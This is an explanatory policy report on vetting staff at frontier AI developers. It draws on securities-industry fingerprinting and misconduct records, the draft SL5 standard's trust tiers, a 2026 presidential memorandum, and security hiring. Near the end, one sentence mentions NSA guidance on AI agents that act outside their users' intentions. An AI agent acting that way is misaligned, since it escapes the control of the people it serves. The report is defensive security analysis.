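Nuclear plants can check their workers against FBI records because Congress authorised it, and American brokerage firms have the same power on a much larger scale. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the industry and supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that registers brokers and writes many of their rules. FINRA (2026) counted 639,723 registered representatives, the people licensed to sell securities such as shares and bonds, at 3,184 firms in 2025. Between 40,000 and 45,000 people enter the profession each year. Firms put them through a quick, cheap check, then add to a permanent record that later employers have to read.

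### Who has to give fingerprints

Thieves stole large numbers of securities in the late 1960s, and Senate witnesses later testified that organised crime was making good money from them. Firms could not easily find out which of their staff had criminal records. Congress responded with a fingerprinting law, which the SEC put into effect in 1976 through Rule 17f-2, according to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024).

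The rule in eCFR's *Fingerprinting of securities industry personnel* covers the partners, directors, officers and employees of brokers, dealers, stock exchange members and the companies that record and settle trades. A broker can exempt people who don't sell securities, don't regularly handle securities, money or the original records of them, and don't directly supervise anyone who does. The firm must keep a written notice of which jobs it has exempted and how it keeps those people away from the money and records. An AI developer could use nearly the same notice, listing the teams that skip the deeper checks and the controls that stop them from reaching the model weights.

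The SEC estimated in its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2024) that about 4,480 firms submit 289,780 new sets of fingerprints a year. That is roughly half the number of Secret and Top Secret investigations that DCSA conducts for the government. According to FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Fingerprint Processing*, the FBI typically returns results within 48 hours and charges $13 per check. A Secret clearance, by contrast, takes months. The fingerprint check is fast because the FBI only compares the prints with records it already has, and nobody interviews former colleagues or assesses the applicant's character.

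New brokers don't have to wait even two days for their fingerprint results before starting work, whereas nuclear plants don't let new workers start until the results arrive. A brokerage firm has 30 days to submit the prints after it applies to register someone. FINRA's *Additional Fingerprint Submissions* gives the person's status as "approved pending results" while the FBI processes them. If the prints haven't arrived by the deadline, the person must stop doing business until they do. This risk is reasonable if the worst outcome is a theft that insurance can cover, but if a new engineer at an AI developer had access to the model weights for 30 days and stole them, the developer might never get them back.

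Foreign nationals must also give fingerprints, though an FBI search will probably reveal little about someone who recently arrived in the United States. The rule applies only to new hires, so it doesn't require another check while an employee stays at the firm.

### The forms that follow a broker

To register someone, a firm files Form U4, which covers the applicant's past jobs, addresses, other businesses and any criminal or disciplinary history. The firm must first investigate the person's character, reputation, qualifications and experience, and contact their employers from the past three years. Within 30 days of filing, it must verify the form, partly by searching national public records for crimes, bankruptcies, court judgments and liens (legal claims on property over unpaid debts). The search doesn't have to go beyond the United States, although FINRA says some firms may find a foreign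 search necessary. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-05* (2015) explains these duties and mentions a company that charged $10 to $13 per background check.

When a broker leaves a firm for any reason, the firm has 30 days to file Form U5 and state why. It must give the broker a copy and amend the form if it later learns of a reportable matter, according to FINRA's *Form U5*. The form must also disclose whether the broker was under investigation when they left. The next firm to register the broker has to read their latest Form U5. A broker's former employer therefore can't just confirm the dates of employment, which is all that many nuclear workers' former employers do.

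Both forms go into a central database, and FINRA publishes part of its contents on BrokerCheck, a website where customers can look up an adviser. When a broker joins an unrelated firm, the new firm still has to verify the form and search the public records again, even if the broker left the last firm only a week earlier. The nuclear industry's database speeds up transfers more, because one plant can accept another's checks.

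### Convictions that bar people from banks

Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act also bars anyone convicted of a crime involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from working at an insured bank, unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) consents in writing. The bar extends to people who avoided a conviction by entering a diversion programme. A bank must make a "reasonable, documented inquiry" into applicants' records, and a knowing violation can cost $1 million a day, according to the law firm Littler.

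Congress loosened the bar in December 2022. It no longer covers most offences if they were committed at least seven years ago or the person left prison at least five years ago. People who offended at 21 or younger wait only 30 months after sentencing, and minor offences such as shoplifting and fare evasion stop counting after a year. These time limits do not apply to some serious crimes. The FDIC's matching rule, which took effect in October 2024, confirmed that convictions by foreign courts count, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024), though banks have the same trouble finding these as other private employers do.

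The old bar seems to have kept out few people who asked for an exception. In the five years before the change, the FDIC approved 276 of the 345 complete applications it dealt with, according to its *Fair Hiring in Banking Act Report to Congress* (2024). It refused none, partly because some applicants withdrew when they expected a refusal. Over the next two years it handled only 12 applications, and returned ten of those because the applicant no longer needed permission. These figures leave out people who saw the rule and never applied, so the old bar may have excluded many more. An AI developer that wrote its own list of disqualifying crimes would do well to include time limits from the start, because a shoplifting conviction from university, for example, is very weak evidence that an engineer will copy model weights.

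### References between British employers

In Britain, a new employer gets similar information directly from past employers rather than from a central file of people's reasons for leaving. Since March 2017, banks and some other financial firms have had to ask every employer from the past six years for a "regulatory reference" before appointing anyone to a senior post or to another job in which they could do serious harm. Past employers that are themselves regulated firms must answer on a standard template, which covers breaches of conduct rules, any discipline that followed and anything else relevant to whether the person is fit for the job. The reference can include serious misconduct from more than six years ago.

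The Financial Conduct Authority, the main regulator of these firms' conduct, normally expects a reply within six weeks. This is slower than an American database search, but the duty to reply also prevents a firm from promising silence in a settlement with a departing employee. If the firm discovers misconduct after the person has left, it must correct the reference and send the new version to their current employer.

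### What happened to advisers with misconduct records

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) provides the best evidence on whether shared records work. It uses BrokerCheck records to follow everyone registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people, from job to job. FINRA sorts the entries into 23 categories, and the study counts six as misconduct, including criminal convictions, penalties from regulators, dismissals after allegations, and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award. Some advisers with these entries may have done nothing wrong, because a firm may settle a weak complaint to save legal fees. Some advisers without them will have cheated customers who never noticed.

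By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record. Of the advisers with a record who were registered at the time of the study, 27% had at least two offences, though the paper's abstract gives the share of repeat offenders as about a third. Bad luck can't explain this many repeat offenders. An average adviser has a 0.6% chance of a new misconduct entry in any year, and the offenders worked for an average of 3.6 more years after their first entry. If misconduct were random, the share with a second entry would be 1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6, or about 2%.

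The economists then compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with an earlier offence were about 2.4 percentage points more likely to commit a new one, which makes them roughly five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. The risk falls from 11% in the year after an offence to about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth.

The table shows where advisers were a year later.

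| One year later | Advisers with new misconduct | Other advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| At another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Out of the industry | 27% | 9% |

Firms were fairly strict with their own staff, since 48% of advisers who committed misconduct left their firm within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left after misconduct had a new job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% for people who left with no recent misconduct. Nearly three-quarters of all offenders were still advising or selling a year after the offence.

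The new employers hired these people even though they could all read the record and the rules required them to look at it. Egan and colleagues found that offenders tended to move to firms that already employed more people with records and were less likely to dismiss anyone for a new offence. Misconduct was more common at firms serving ordinary households, who may not know that BrokerCheck exists. The economists suggest that some firms in effect specialise in such customers, while others use a clean reputation to attract business, but they accept that the evidence isn't conclusive.

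So disclosure doesn't stop firms from hiring known offenders, but it may still do some good. Advisers whose misconduct led to larger payouts found it harder to get another job, which suggests that employers gave some weight to the severity of the offence. The study also can't measure how many people behaved honestly because they knew an offence would stay on their record. Nearly every adviser in the country was in the same system, so there was nobody to compare them with.

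### First offences and foreign ties

Screening for past dishonesty will miss people who haven't been dishonest yet or haven't been caught. The study's figures imply that, out of 10,000 advisers, roughly 730 would have a record and about 60 would commit new misconduct in a given year. If advisers with records are five times as likely to offend as the average adviser, they account for about 22 of the 60. The other 38 have clean records, so a firm that refused to hire any known offender would still face most of the new misconduct.

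The share of clean records would probably be higher for an AI developer. Spies who get caught usually go to prison or leave the country, so few can steal from a second employer. Many also seem to decide to steal only after they are hired, so employment records would help only if they had already done something similar in an earlier job.

The financial checks also barely cover foreign influence. None of the rules requires a firm to ask about relatives abroad or approaches from a foreign government. Form U4 includes a question about other businesses, but someone like Linwei Ding, who hid his from Google, could leave them out.

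### A shared record for AI developers

Such a record might catch people whose misconduct is less dramatic than spying. Suppose a developer finds that an engineer has been copying source code to a personal account. It has no proof that the code went any further and doesn't want the publicity, so it lets the engineer resign. A month later a rival hires the engineer and gives them access to its weights. If developers had to file something like a Form U5, the rival would know to ask what had happened. The record would have been little use against Ding, who had his own company to go to.

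A shared record would also make transfers a little faster, because the new employer could confirm the dates and the reason for leaving at once instead of contacting former managers. The employer would still have to check identity, criminal records and foreign ties itself.

AI developers would have stronger reasons than brokerage firms to act on a bad record. Much of the harm from a dishonest adviser falls on the firm's customers, while a developer that hires a thief may lose its own secrets. But developers, unlike most brokerage firms, might also see a bad record as a reason to hire, because a researcher who took training methods from one company could be very useful to a rival.

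Firms also risk being sued over what they write on a Form U5. In May 2026 a FINRA panel ordered J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $4.25 million to a broker who called his dismissal defamatory, a decision the bank strongly disputes (ThinkAdvisor (2026)). SIFMA, the industry's trade association, argues in *Form U5 Defamation Claims for Money Damages* (2024) that such awards push firms to make their entries as "bare bones" as the rules allow. SIFMA represents the firms that have to pay, and its claim that these cases are on the rise doesn't fit the recent numbers very well. FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics* show 104 cases of alleged libel or slander on a Form U5 in 2023, 82 in 2025 and 74 in the first nine months of 2026. If about a fifth of brokers still leave their firm each year, fewer than one form in a thousand leads to a claim. But claims would also be rare if firms had learned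 to leave out anything a broker might sue over.

Brokers' employers have some legal protection when they write these entries. Most states shield statements made in good faith, and New York protects them completely. FINRA is considering changes to how its arbitrators decide these claims (ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Seeks to Revamp Controversial Arbitration Rules* (2026)). No rule obliges AI developers to report anything, so they would have to rely on the ordinary law of references. In California, that law protects an employer that answers a prospective employer's questions about someone's work honestly and on credible evidence. It less clearly protects a company that files an accusation in a database before anyone has asked.

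Blacklisting worries me-too employers less than it should worry researchers.

Employers that reject someone simply because another company did lose only one candidate, but they can end that person's career. A broker with a bad record has more than 3,000 other firms to try, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. In 2009 Britain's data protection regulator seized a secret file on more than 3,000 workers, which dozens of construction companies had used to screen applicants. Many entries concerned trade union activity or complaints about safety. An AI developer could likewise describe a researcher who had raised safety concerns as someone who "mishandled confidential information", and the researcher might struggle to prove otherwise. Even in finance, which has an established system for disputes, FINRA cases that went to a regular hearing took an average of 16.4 months in 2026.

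A shared record could also create risks under competition law. In 2010 the Justice Department accused Google, Apple and four other technology companies of agreeing not to approach each other's staff, and four of the companies later paid $415 million to settle their employees' claims. Sharing facts about misconduct is different from agreeing not to recruit, but if every developer promised to reject anyone with a bad entry, that would look much more like a joint boycott. Each company would have to make its own hiring decisions, and the record would have to leave out pay and current projects.

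The British approach would suit AI developers better than a central database. An applicant for one of the few jobs with direct access to weights would consent to a reference, and each AI developer that had employed them would answer the same short list of questions about proven breaches of security rules. The applicant would see the answers and could reply to them. These references would reveal most concealed dismissals without creating a file on everyone in the field that a foreign intelligence service could steal. The system would work only if developers had agreed in advance to answer, since no regulator can make them. A company that hired someone despite a bad reference could record its reasons and limit their access at first, much as brokers place some new recruits under special supervision.

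## A private clearance system for AI developers, and the government's offer to help

References between AI developers would work better if the companies agreed on what a vetted employee is. A draft standard published in March 2026 would give them a common definition by sorting staff into five tiers of trust. The companies would run this system themselves in place of government clearances. In June the White House told four agencies to offer AI companies help with security, and listed vetting among the options.

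### From RAND's levels to a draft standard

The draft builds on RAND's 2024 report on model weights, which listed ways to attack a company through its people, including bribery, extortion and placing an agent as a job candidate. The report's personnel measures range from an insider threat programme at SL3 to supervised access for everyone at SL5. They have less evidence behind them than its computer security measures, since only two of the 32 experts RAND interviewed specialised in insider threats. RAND considered only what companies could do on their own and left government help for others to study.

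The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has tried to turn the top security level, SL5, into rules that developers can follow. Version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

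The draft's acknowledgments, which were still incomplete, list 19 people, including Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the contents. One of the task force's five working groups dealt with personnel, but none of the people listed has a job title in staff vetting.

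### Five tiers of trust

Under the draft, a company gives every job a Sensitivity Level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the job's access to protected models and critical security systems. The company reviews these levels every year and whenever a job's duties change. This suits AI research, where duties change faster than at a nuclear plant.

| Tier | What the employee agrees to | Vetting and monitoring |
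|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | A standard non-disclosure agreement and monitoring | Disclosure form, basic checks, periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same as SenL-1 | Much the same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Deeper checks and closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also to give notice of travel and follow two-person rules | Adds interviews with the employee and their references |
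| SenL-5 | Also to follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving | Interviews and intensive monitoring of sensitive work; new screening every 13 months |

SenL-1 covers ordinary company access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. The draft leaves the definitions of the middle tiers and the criteria for adjudication to a separate SenL Framework Document, dated November 2025. These details matter because Dr Lin, the imaginary researcher who tests unreleased models, would have to report her foreign contacts at SenL-3 but not at SenL-2. Two companies that put her job in different tiers could not simply accept each other's decisions.

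The SenL-3 duties would have applied to the outside jobs Linwei Ding held while at Google and to the approaches Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly received from a Saudi royal, but they would have helped only if both men had reported honestly.

### A private version of the government's questionnaire

Staff at every tier would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for government clearances. The company would check the answers using only sources a private employer can lawfully access, and an employee who lied would usually risk only their job.

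Giving the full form to everyone seems excessive. A receptionist with no access to models would have to disclose much of what the government asks of applicants for a Top Secret clearance. Just Security would reserve its detailed questionnaire for the few people who can reach raw weights or safeguards. A company with offices in Europe would have to justify each question under data protection law. Any company would also be holding files on the private lives of its whole staff, much like those that hackers stole from the US government's personnel office. A short form for the lower tiers would avoid most of these problems and lose little protection.

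The repeat screening is frequent compared with that at nuclear plants, which repeat criminal checks every three to five years, and at the national laboratories, which review foreign researchers every two years. The US government now relies on continuous vetting instead of periodic screening, but a private company has more reason to repeat its screening because it receives fewer alerts about arrests and debts.

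Suppose a developer has 300 people at SenL-5. Screening them every 13 months means about 277 cases a year. If each case takes an investigator three days, that is about 830 days of work a year, or roughly four full-time investigators. This doesn't include new hires or the lower tiers.

Thiergart and colleagues list several legal problems as unresolved. They ask whether the monitoring is feasible under the stricter privacy laws of California and Illinois, and what would count as equivalent screening for people who aren't US citizens or who work in foreign offices.

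A company could grant provisional access during vetting if it added safeguards, which the draft again leaves to the Framework Document. A new researcher, for example, might have to work under escort or only on older models.

### Red Zones, escorts and pairs

At SL5 a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Every computer on that network would sit in a Red Zone, a windowless, shielded space built to the government's rules for secure rooms. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, would need a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the company would log everything they did.

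This would probably make the top tier much larger than its description implies. The weights would stay in Weight Enclaves, which are smaller, sealed-off parts of the network, but researchers who never touch the weights would still use the wider network. The office where they work, perhaps in San Francisco, would also have to be a Red Zone, so they would need either SenL-5 vetting or an escort all day. A developer with 300 such researchers would have to put most of them through the deepest checks or take other SenL-5 staff away from their own work to escort them.

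The two-person rule increases the number of people needed. Keeping two people in one Red Zone around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight full-time jobs. A company with several sites would need that many people at each site, although researchers on shift could fill some of the hours.

Sensitive operations on the weights would also need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because private vetting has limits against sophisticated adversaries. Suppose a foreign service has two agents among 200 engineers who can approve such operations. If one of them asks to copy the weights and software picks the second approver at random, the other agent will be picked about once in 199 requests. An honest colleague would probably have questioned the requests long before then. If the first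 agent can choose the approver, the rule won't stop them. The US standards agency's guidance, on which the draft builds, suggests rotating approvers.

Other parts of the design would limit the damage if vetting failed. Nobody could write and run code freely inside a Weight Enclave, because the company would test and sign all code first. A physical limit on outgoing data would make sending the weights out over the network very slow. Neither measure would protect know-how that a researcher remembers.

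### Whether private vetting can stop a state

Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited," and the first open question they list is whether it is adequate. They suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority.

An undated working version of the standard, apparently later than the March draft, gives the government a larger role. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* describes two options. In the first, a formal partnership would use the government's existing powers to investigate and adjudicate. The task force says this would give the strongest assurance but might need new law. In the second, companies would run the SenL tiers themselves, ideally with information from the government. The new text no longer mentions the Private SF-86 and describes vetting at the highest tiers as an active area of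 research. The change may be only partial, since the same version's overview, *Security Architecture*, still presents the tiers as the best approximation of clearances that companies can achieve.

This doubt seems justified. The tiers would handle debts, hidden jobs and careless behaviour reasonably well, and interviews would add information that most commercial checks lack. They would be much less effective against a trained agent with a genuine career and honest referees. Such an agent might appear only in an intelligence agency's files, if anywhere. The government path would partly fix this weakness, although the government has cleared people who went on to spy.

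The working version also requires vetting for unescorted access to Weight Enclaves, whereas the March draft required SenL-5 for every Red Zone. If the task force makes the same change throughout the standard, far fewer researchers would need the top tier.

### The offer in NSPM-11

The government had made an offer of this kind on 5 June 2026. Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. They had 120 days, until 3 October.

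The memorandum requires the agencies to develop partnerships, but not to help with vetting. The partnerships "may include" such help, along with sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in which experts attack a company's AI systems, and better security for data centres. The memorandum names no legal authority for vetting private employees, applies only within existing law and budgets, and gives companies no right to demand help. The Pentagon could bring in DCSA's background investigators. A fingerprint check would depend on the FBI's records, but the FBI isn't among the four agencies that have to form partnerships, although its director received the memorandum.

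The law firm Crowell's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, describes the partnerships as voluntary, but a company might find it hard to refuse. The same memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and a week after it came out the Commerce Department imposed its export order on Anthropic. A developer might accept help with vetting partly to stay on good terms with officials.

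Another part of the memorandum could indirectly get a few developers' staff vetted. It orders work on a "strategic reserve" of AI specialists from outside government to help with national security problems. If members needed classified information, an agency could sponsor them for clearances. Their employers would benefit from the investigation, but agencies would choose people for their usefulness to the government, so they might never include many of the people who guard the weights.

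### What happened after the deadline

On 4 October, the day after the deadline, President Trump announced a new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started another 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027. Members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They agreed to commission a report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models, and they plan a system for developers to report breaches and jailbreaks. Staff vetting is not among the announced topics, though it could come up under cybersecurity.

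The NSA's AI Security Center, which was to handle the agency's part of the partnerships, seems to have become the Super Intelligence Security Center. In October it helped publish ten practices for dealing with AI agents that act outside their users' intentions (NSA (2026)), but the guidance does not cover the conduct of employees.

No vetting partnership appears to have become public by early December. Agencies may have arranged some quietly with developers, since neither side would want foreign intelligence services to know which staff it was checking.

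The government's plans also differ from an earlier proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. In it, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, wanted the cyber defence agency CISA to work with DCSA on a screening process for AI staff with sensitive access, without slowing hiring too much. Nevo thought this might require exceptions to employment law and cited the nuclear industry as a precedent. CISA has no visible role in the new task force, according to Geller (2026), *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

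Nevo also proposed faster clearances for key industry staff, so that officials could share classified warnings with them, and a clear procedure for employees who receive threats. Under the proposal, government teams would attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes using an insider's login to see how much damage a rogue employee could do. This would not tempt anyone to commit a crime, as a test of employees' loyalty would.

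### Three kinds of help with vetting

The smallest kind of help would be a name check, like those the Energy Department's laboratories already get on some foreign researchers. Agencies would search their files for an applicant's name and tell the company if they found something serious, which would fill the largest gap in private vetting.

Name checks would probably require the least new legislation. The Privacy Act generally lets an agency release a person's record with that person's written consent, which a developer could collect from applicants. The agency would still need authority to run searches for a private employer, and intelligence agencies would have to protect their sources. Fingerprint checks would need a law like those for nuclear plants and brokerage firms, and a presidential memorandum can't substitute for that law.

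Alternatively, the government could investigate an applicant and give the company only a recommendation. It already does something similar for port workers. Under a 2002 law, the Transportation Security Administration checks them against criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and issues a card to those who pass. The port learns that a worker has the card without seeing the file. An intelligence agency could likewise warn a developer about an applicant without revealing how it knew.

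The agency could make a mistake that nobody outside it can see, such as confusing Lin with a namesake. The port scheme lets workers appeal to the agency that made the decision, and AI staff would need the same right. A developer that followed the agency's advice could face a discrimination claim, because a memorandum that only permits agencies to help probably doesn't trigger the national-security exception in Title VII. Congress could solve both problems in the law that sets up a scheme for AI staff.

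The most the government could do is fully investigate and adjudicate developers' staff itself, as it does for clearances. Clearances, however, are only for classified work. The government also vets people for "public trust" positions, which can be sensitive without involving secrets, but the hiring agency makes those decisions about its own positions, as RAND explains in a guide to federal vetting. To extend either system to a company's unclassified work, Congress would almost certainly have to create a new category and decide whether foreign researchers could apply. Developers' staff would also join the same slow queue as contractors.

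Name checks look like the best place to start, because they could cover foreign staff as well as citizens and would add little to the government's investigation queue. Full investigations make more sense for the few people who could copy the weights or switch off the controls that protect them.

### What developers have promised

Developers' own safety frameworks have set less ambitious goals. Nevo criticised the versions that Google DeepMind and OpenAI published in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which isn't meant to stop insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI, in Nevo's account, did not commit to any specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their policies since.

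In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter security standard to its most capable model and said explicitly that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. This disclosure is more useful to outsiders than a general promise to manage insider risk, because they learn which attackers the company doesn't claim to stop.

Developers now seem to take the problem more seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA. Former intelligence officers could run the interviews that the upper SenL tiers require. But neither these hires nor helping to draft the SL5 standard commits the companies to adopting it. It also remains unclear which checks any of them requires before giving an engineer access to the weights.

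### When the employer is the judge

A private system would let a company decide whether its own critics are trustworthy. Suppose an engineer argues that a new model is unsafe to release, quarrels with managers about it and then contacts a regulator. Insider-threat guidance quoted in the SL5 draft lists "disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers" among possible warning signs, and recommends using personnel records to find them. Under the draft, the insider threat team could suspend someone's access when risk indicators appeared. At SL5, the engineer would then need an escort to enter the rooms where the work happens. The company could sideline a critic this way without firing anyone or proving misconduct.

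Setbacks at work contributed to some of the thefts that Jaros and colleagues studied, so a company can't ignore resentment. But far more employees resent their managers than steal from their employers, so resentment alone is a poor reason to remove access. Conduct such as copying files without a reason is much better evidence, and it doesn't depend on a person's opinions about safety.

Bias could also work in an employee's favor. Managers who need a star researcher to finish a model may press the security team to overlook the researcher's undeclared company abroad. Separating adjudicators from management would help with both problems. For example, adjudicators could report to the board, and no executive would be able to overrule their decisions about employees who work on that executive's projects.

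Employees would also need a way to appeal. The March draft doesn't provide one, though the Framework Document or a later version could. A fair procedure would give the employee written reasons and a quick hearing before someone outside the company. It would keep them on full pay in the meantime, and forbid adjudicators from treating a safety complaint or a report to a regulator as evidence of disloyalty. Government reviewers rejected about 9% of proposed refusals of contractors' clearances in a year, which suggests that such a procedure would catch real errors. Nuclear plants offer a review by the company's own management, which would be weaker protection for someone whose dispute is with management.

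Appeals would cost money and might reveal something to a real spy. However, the company could keep a suspended employee away from the weights during the appeal, so the security risk would be small. Making the reviewer independent would be harder, because a reviewer whom the company pays and can replace has a reason to agree with it. Developers could instead share a panel whose members no single company could dismiss.

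Handing the decision to the government wouldn't remove the danger. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had rejected claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. Trump also ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at the security company where Krebs worked, pending a review. An AI researcher who publicly criticised an administration might reasonably prefer a private panel to judge their case.

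## Hiring security engineers at frontier AI developers

A company that adopted the SenL tiers would need investigators to interview its staff, engineers to build the sealed networks and analysts to watch what people do on them. Someone who is good at one of these jobs may be of little use in another. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised all three kinds of job, at salaries well above what most employers pay for security work.

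### What each specialist does

Detection and response engineers build the systems that detect theft. They collect activity records from laptops, servers and cloud accounts, write rules that trigger alerts, and investigate the alerts. A rule that flags uploads like Linwei Ding's is easy to write, but keeping it from also flagging the hundreds of researchers who move large files every day is much harder. In an undated job advert, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, OpenAI asks for at least five years' experience in this work or in insider risk. Anthropic expects its response engineers to handle both outside attackers and insiders, and has also advertised for people to build the data systems that the alerts depend on.

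Identity and infrastructure specialists control what each person, program and server can reach. They issue login credentials, cancel them when someone changes jobs, and try to limit what a stolen password can open. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through an outside contractor's access. Any IT administrator can switch off a contractor's account, but finding every route from that account to a restricted model takes someone who knows the whole system, including its automated accounts.

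Hardware security engineers work on the layers beneath the operating system. In secure boot, a program built into the server's hardware checks the digital signature on the next program before letting it run. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the operating system loads. A security chip also records a fingerprint of each program and signs the list. In a step called attestation, another computer can check this list before sending the server any model weights. If someone has replaced one of the programs, perhaps before the server was delivered, its fingerprint won't match the expected one and the server won't receive the weights.

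Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to design these chains and, in *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026), for another to look for ways to break them. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* covers similar work on physical servers, and OpenAI wants another engineer to secure the AI hardware it designs. A specialist in website security could not easily switch to these jobs. For the offensive role, Anthropic prefers candidates who can find flaws in software without seeing its source code and who have attacked chips physically, for example by disturbing them until they make a mistake.

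Insider-risk investigators work out whether an alert has an innocent explanation. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* reads technical logs, interviews employees and works with the company's lawyers and personnel department. An engineer who reads logs well may still interview badly. A careless question can prompt a thief to destroy evidence or make a loyal employee think the company suspects them of spying. The timing of an interview also matters. Google interviewed Ding before it had found his earlier uploads, so it could not ask about them. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* does this work for unreleased hardware, where the suspect may work for a supplier and the evidence may include shipping records.

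Counterintelligence staff know how foreign services choose and approach people. They can judge whether a well-paid job offer from abroad looks ordinary or like the first step in recruiting a spy, and can help write questions for staff interviews. Careers in Government's *Senior Global Security Investigator*, a repost of an OpenAI advert, calls for at least eight years in counterintelligence or a related field and deep knowledge of geopolitical threats. People learn this work mostly in intelligence agencies, the military and the police. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* describes a related but more technical job, which involves tracking skilled hackers who target the company or misuse its models.

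### Pay, experience and clearances

Some of OpenAI's security staff support its classified government work instead of guarding its commercial models. Its *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* runs security for secret programmes, and its *Personnel Security Specialist* processes employees' clearances. The table compares these two jobs with six that protect the company or its products. One of the six, Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025), finds and fixes flaws in the company's software.

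| Job | Company | Experience | Base salary | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider threat detection engineer | OpenAI | 5+ years | $266,000–$385,000 | Not mentioned |
| Insider risk investigator | Anthropic | 5–8 years, with 3–5 in interviewing | $245,000–$305,000 | Not mentioned |
| Application security engineer | Anthropic | 7+ years preferred | $320,000–$485,000 | Not mentioned |
| Offensive hardware security engineer | Anthropic | 8+ years preferred | $320,000–$405,000 | Not mentioned |
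| Hardware platform security architect | OpenAI | 10+ years | $293,000–$490,000 | Not mentioned |
| Secure manufacturing investigator | OpenAI | 8+ years | $288,000–$425,000 | Not mentioned |
| Special programs security manager | OpenAI | "Substantial" | $158,000–$225,000 | Active Top Secret, intelligence access and polygraph |
| Personnel security specialist | OpenAI | Hands-on work with clearances | $126,000–$175,000 | Active Top Secret and intelligence access |

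Anthropic published the hardware advert in July 2026, and a version of the investigator advert was circulating in August. OpenAI's adverts are undated. The salaries leave out company shares, which can be worth a lot at these firms.

The median American information security analyst earned $124,910 in May 2024, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures quoted by ResumeGeni, a careers site. The bottom of Anthropic's pay range for an investigator is almost twice that, partly because the median includes junior analysts and analysts in cheaper cities.

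None of the adverts for the six jobs that protect the company or its products mentions a clearance, as one would expect for unclassified work. But the reposted OpenAI advert for a counterintelligence investigator asks for a clearance or the "willingness and eligibility to obtain one", a requirement that normally rules out non-citizens. Anthropic says it sponsors visas, including for its insider-risk investigators, though not for every candidate.

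Job adverts are weak evidence of how short-staffed a company is, because one advert can cover a single job or a dozen. Anthropic first published its application security advert in January 2025 and still listed it 19 months later. It may have failed to find anyone suitable, or it may have hired several people and kept the advert open for more. Employers also describe an ideal candidate and settle for less, and Anthropic tells applicants that they needn't meet every requirement. An advert that doesn't mention a clearance also reveals little about how closely the company will vet the person it hires.

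### How large the teams are

The companies publish little about the size of their security teams. The most specific account comes from Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said the team had grown from two part-time members in 2022, Ladish and a colleague, to "a few dozen people" and expected to double soon.

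These figures are nearly three years old, and Ladish described the later team from outside. They still show that a well-funded developer can hire quickly despite a supposed shortage. But headcount is a poor measure of a team's strength, because thirty engineers who secure web applications can't do the work of three who understand firmware, the software built into hardware.

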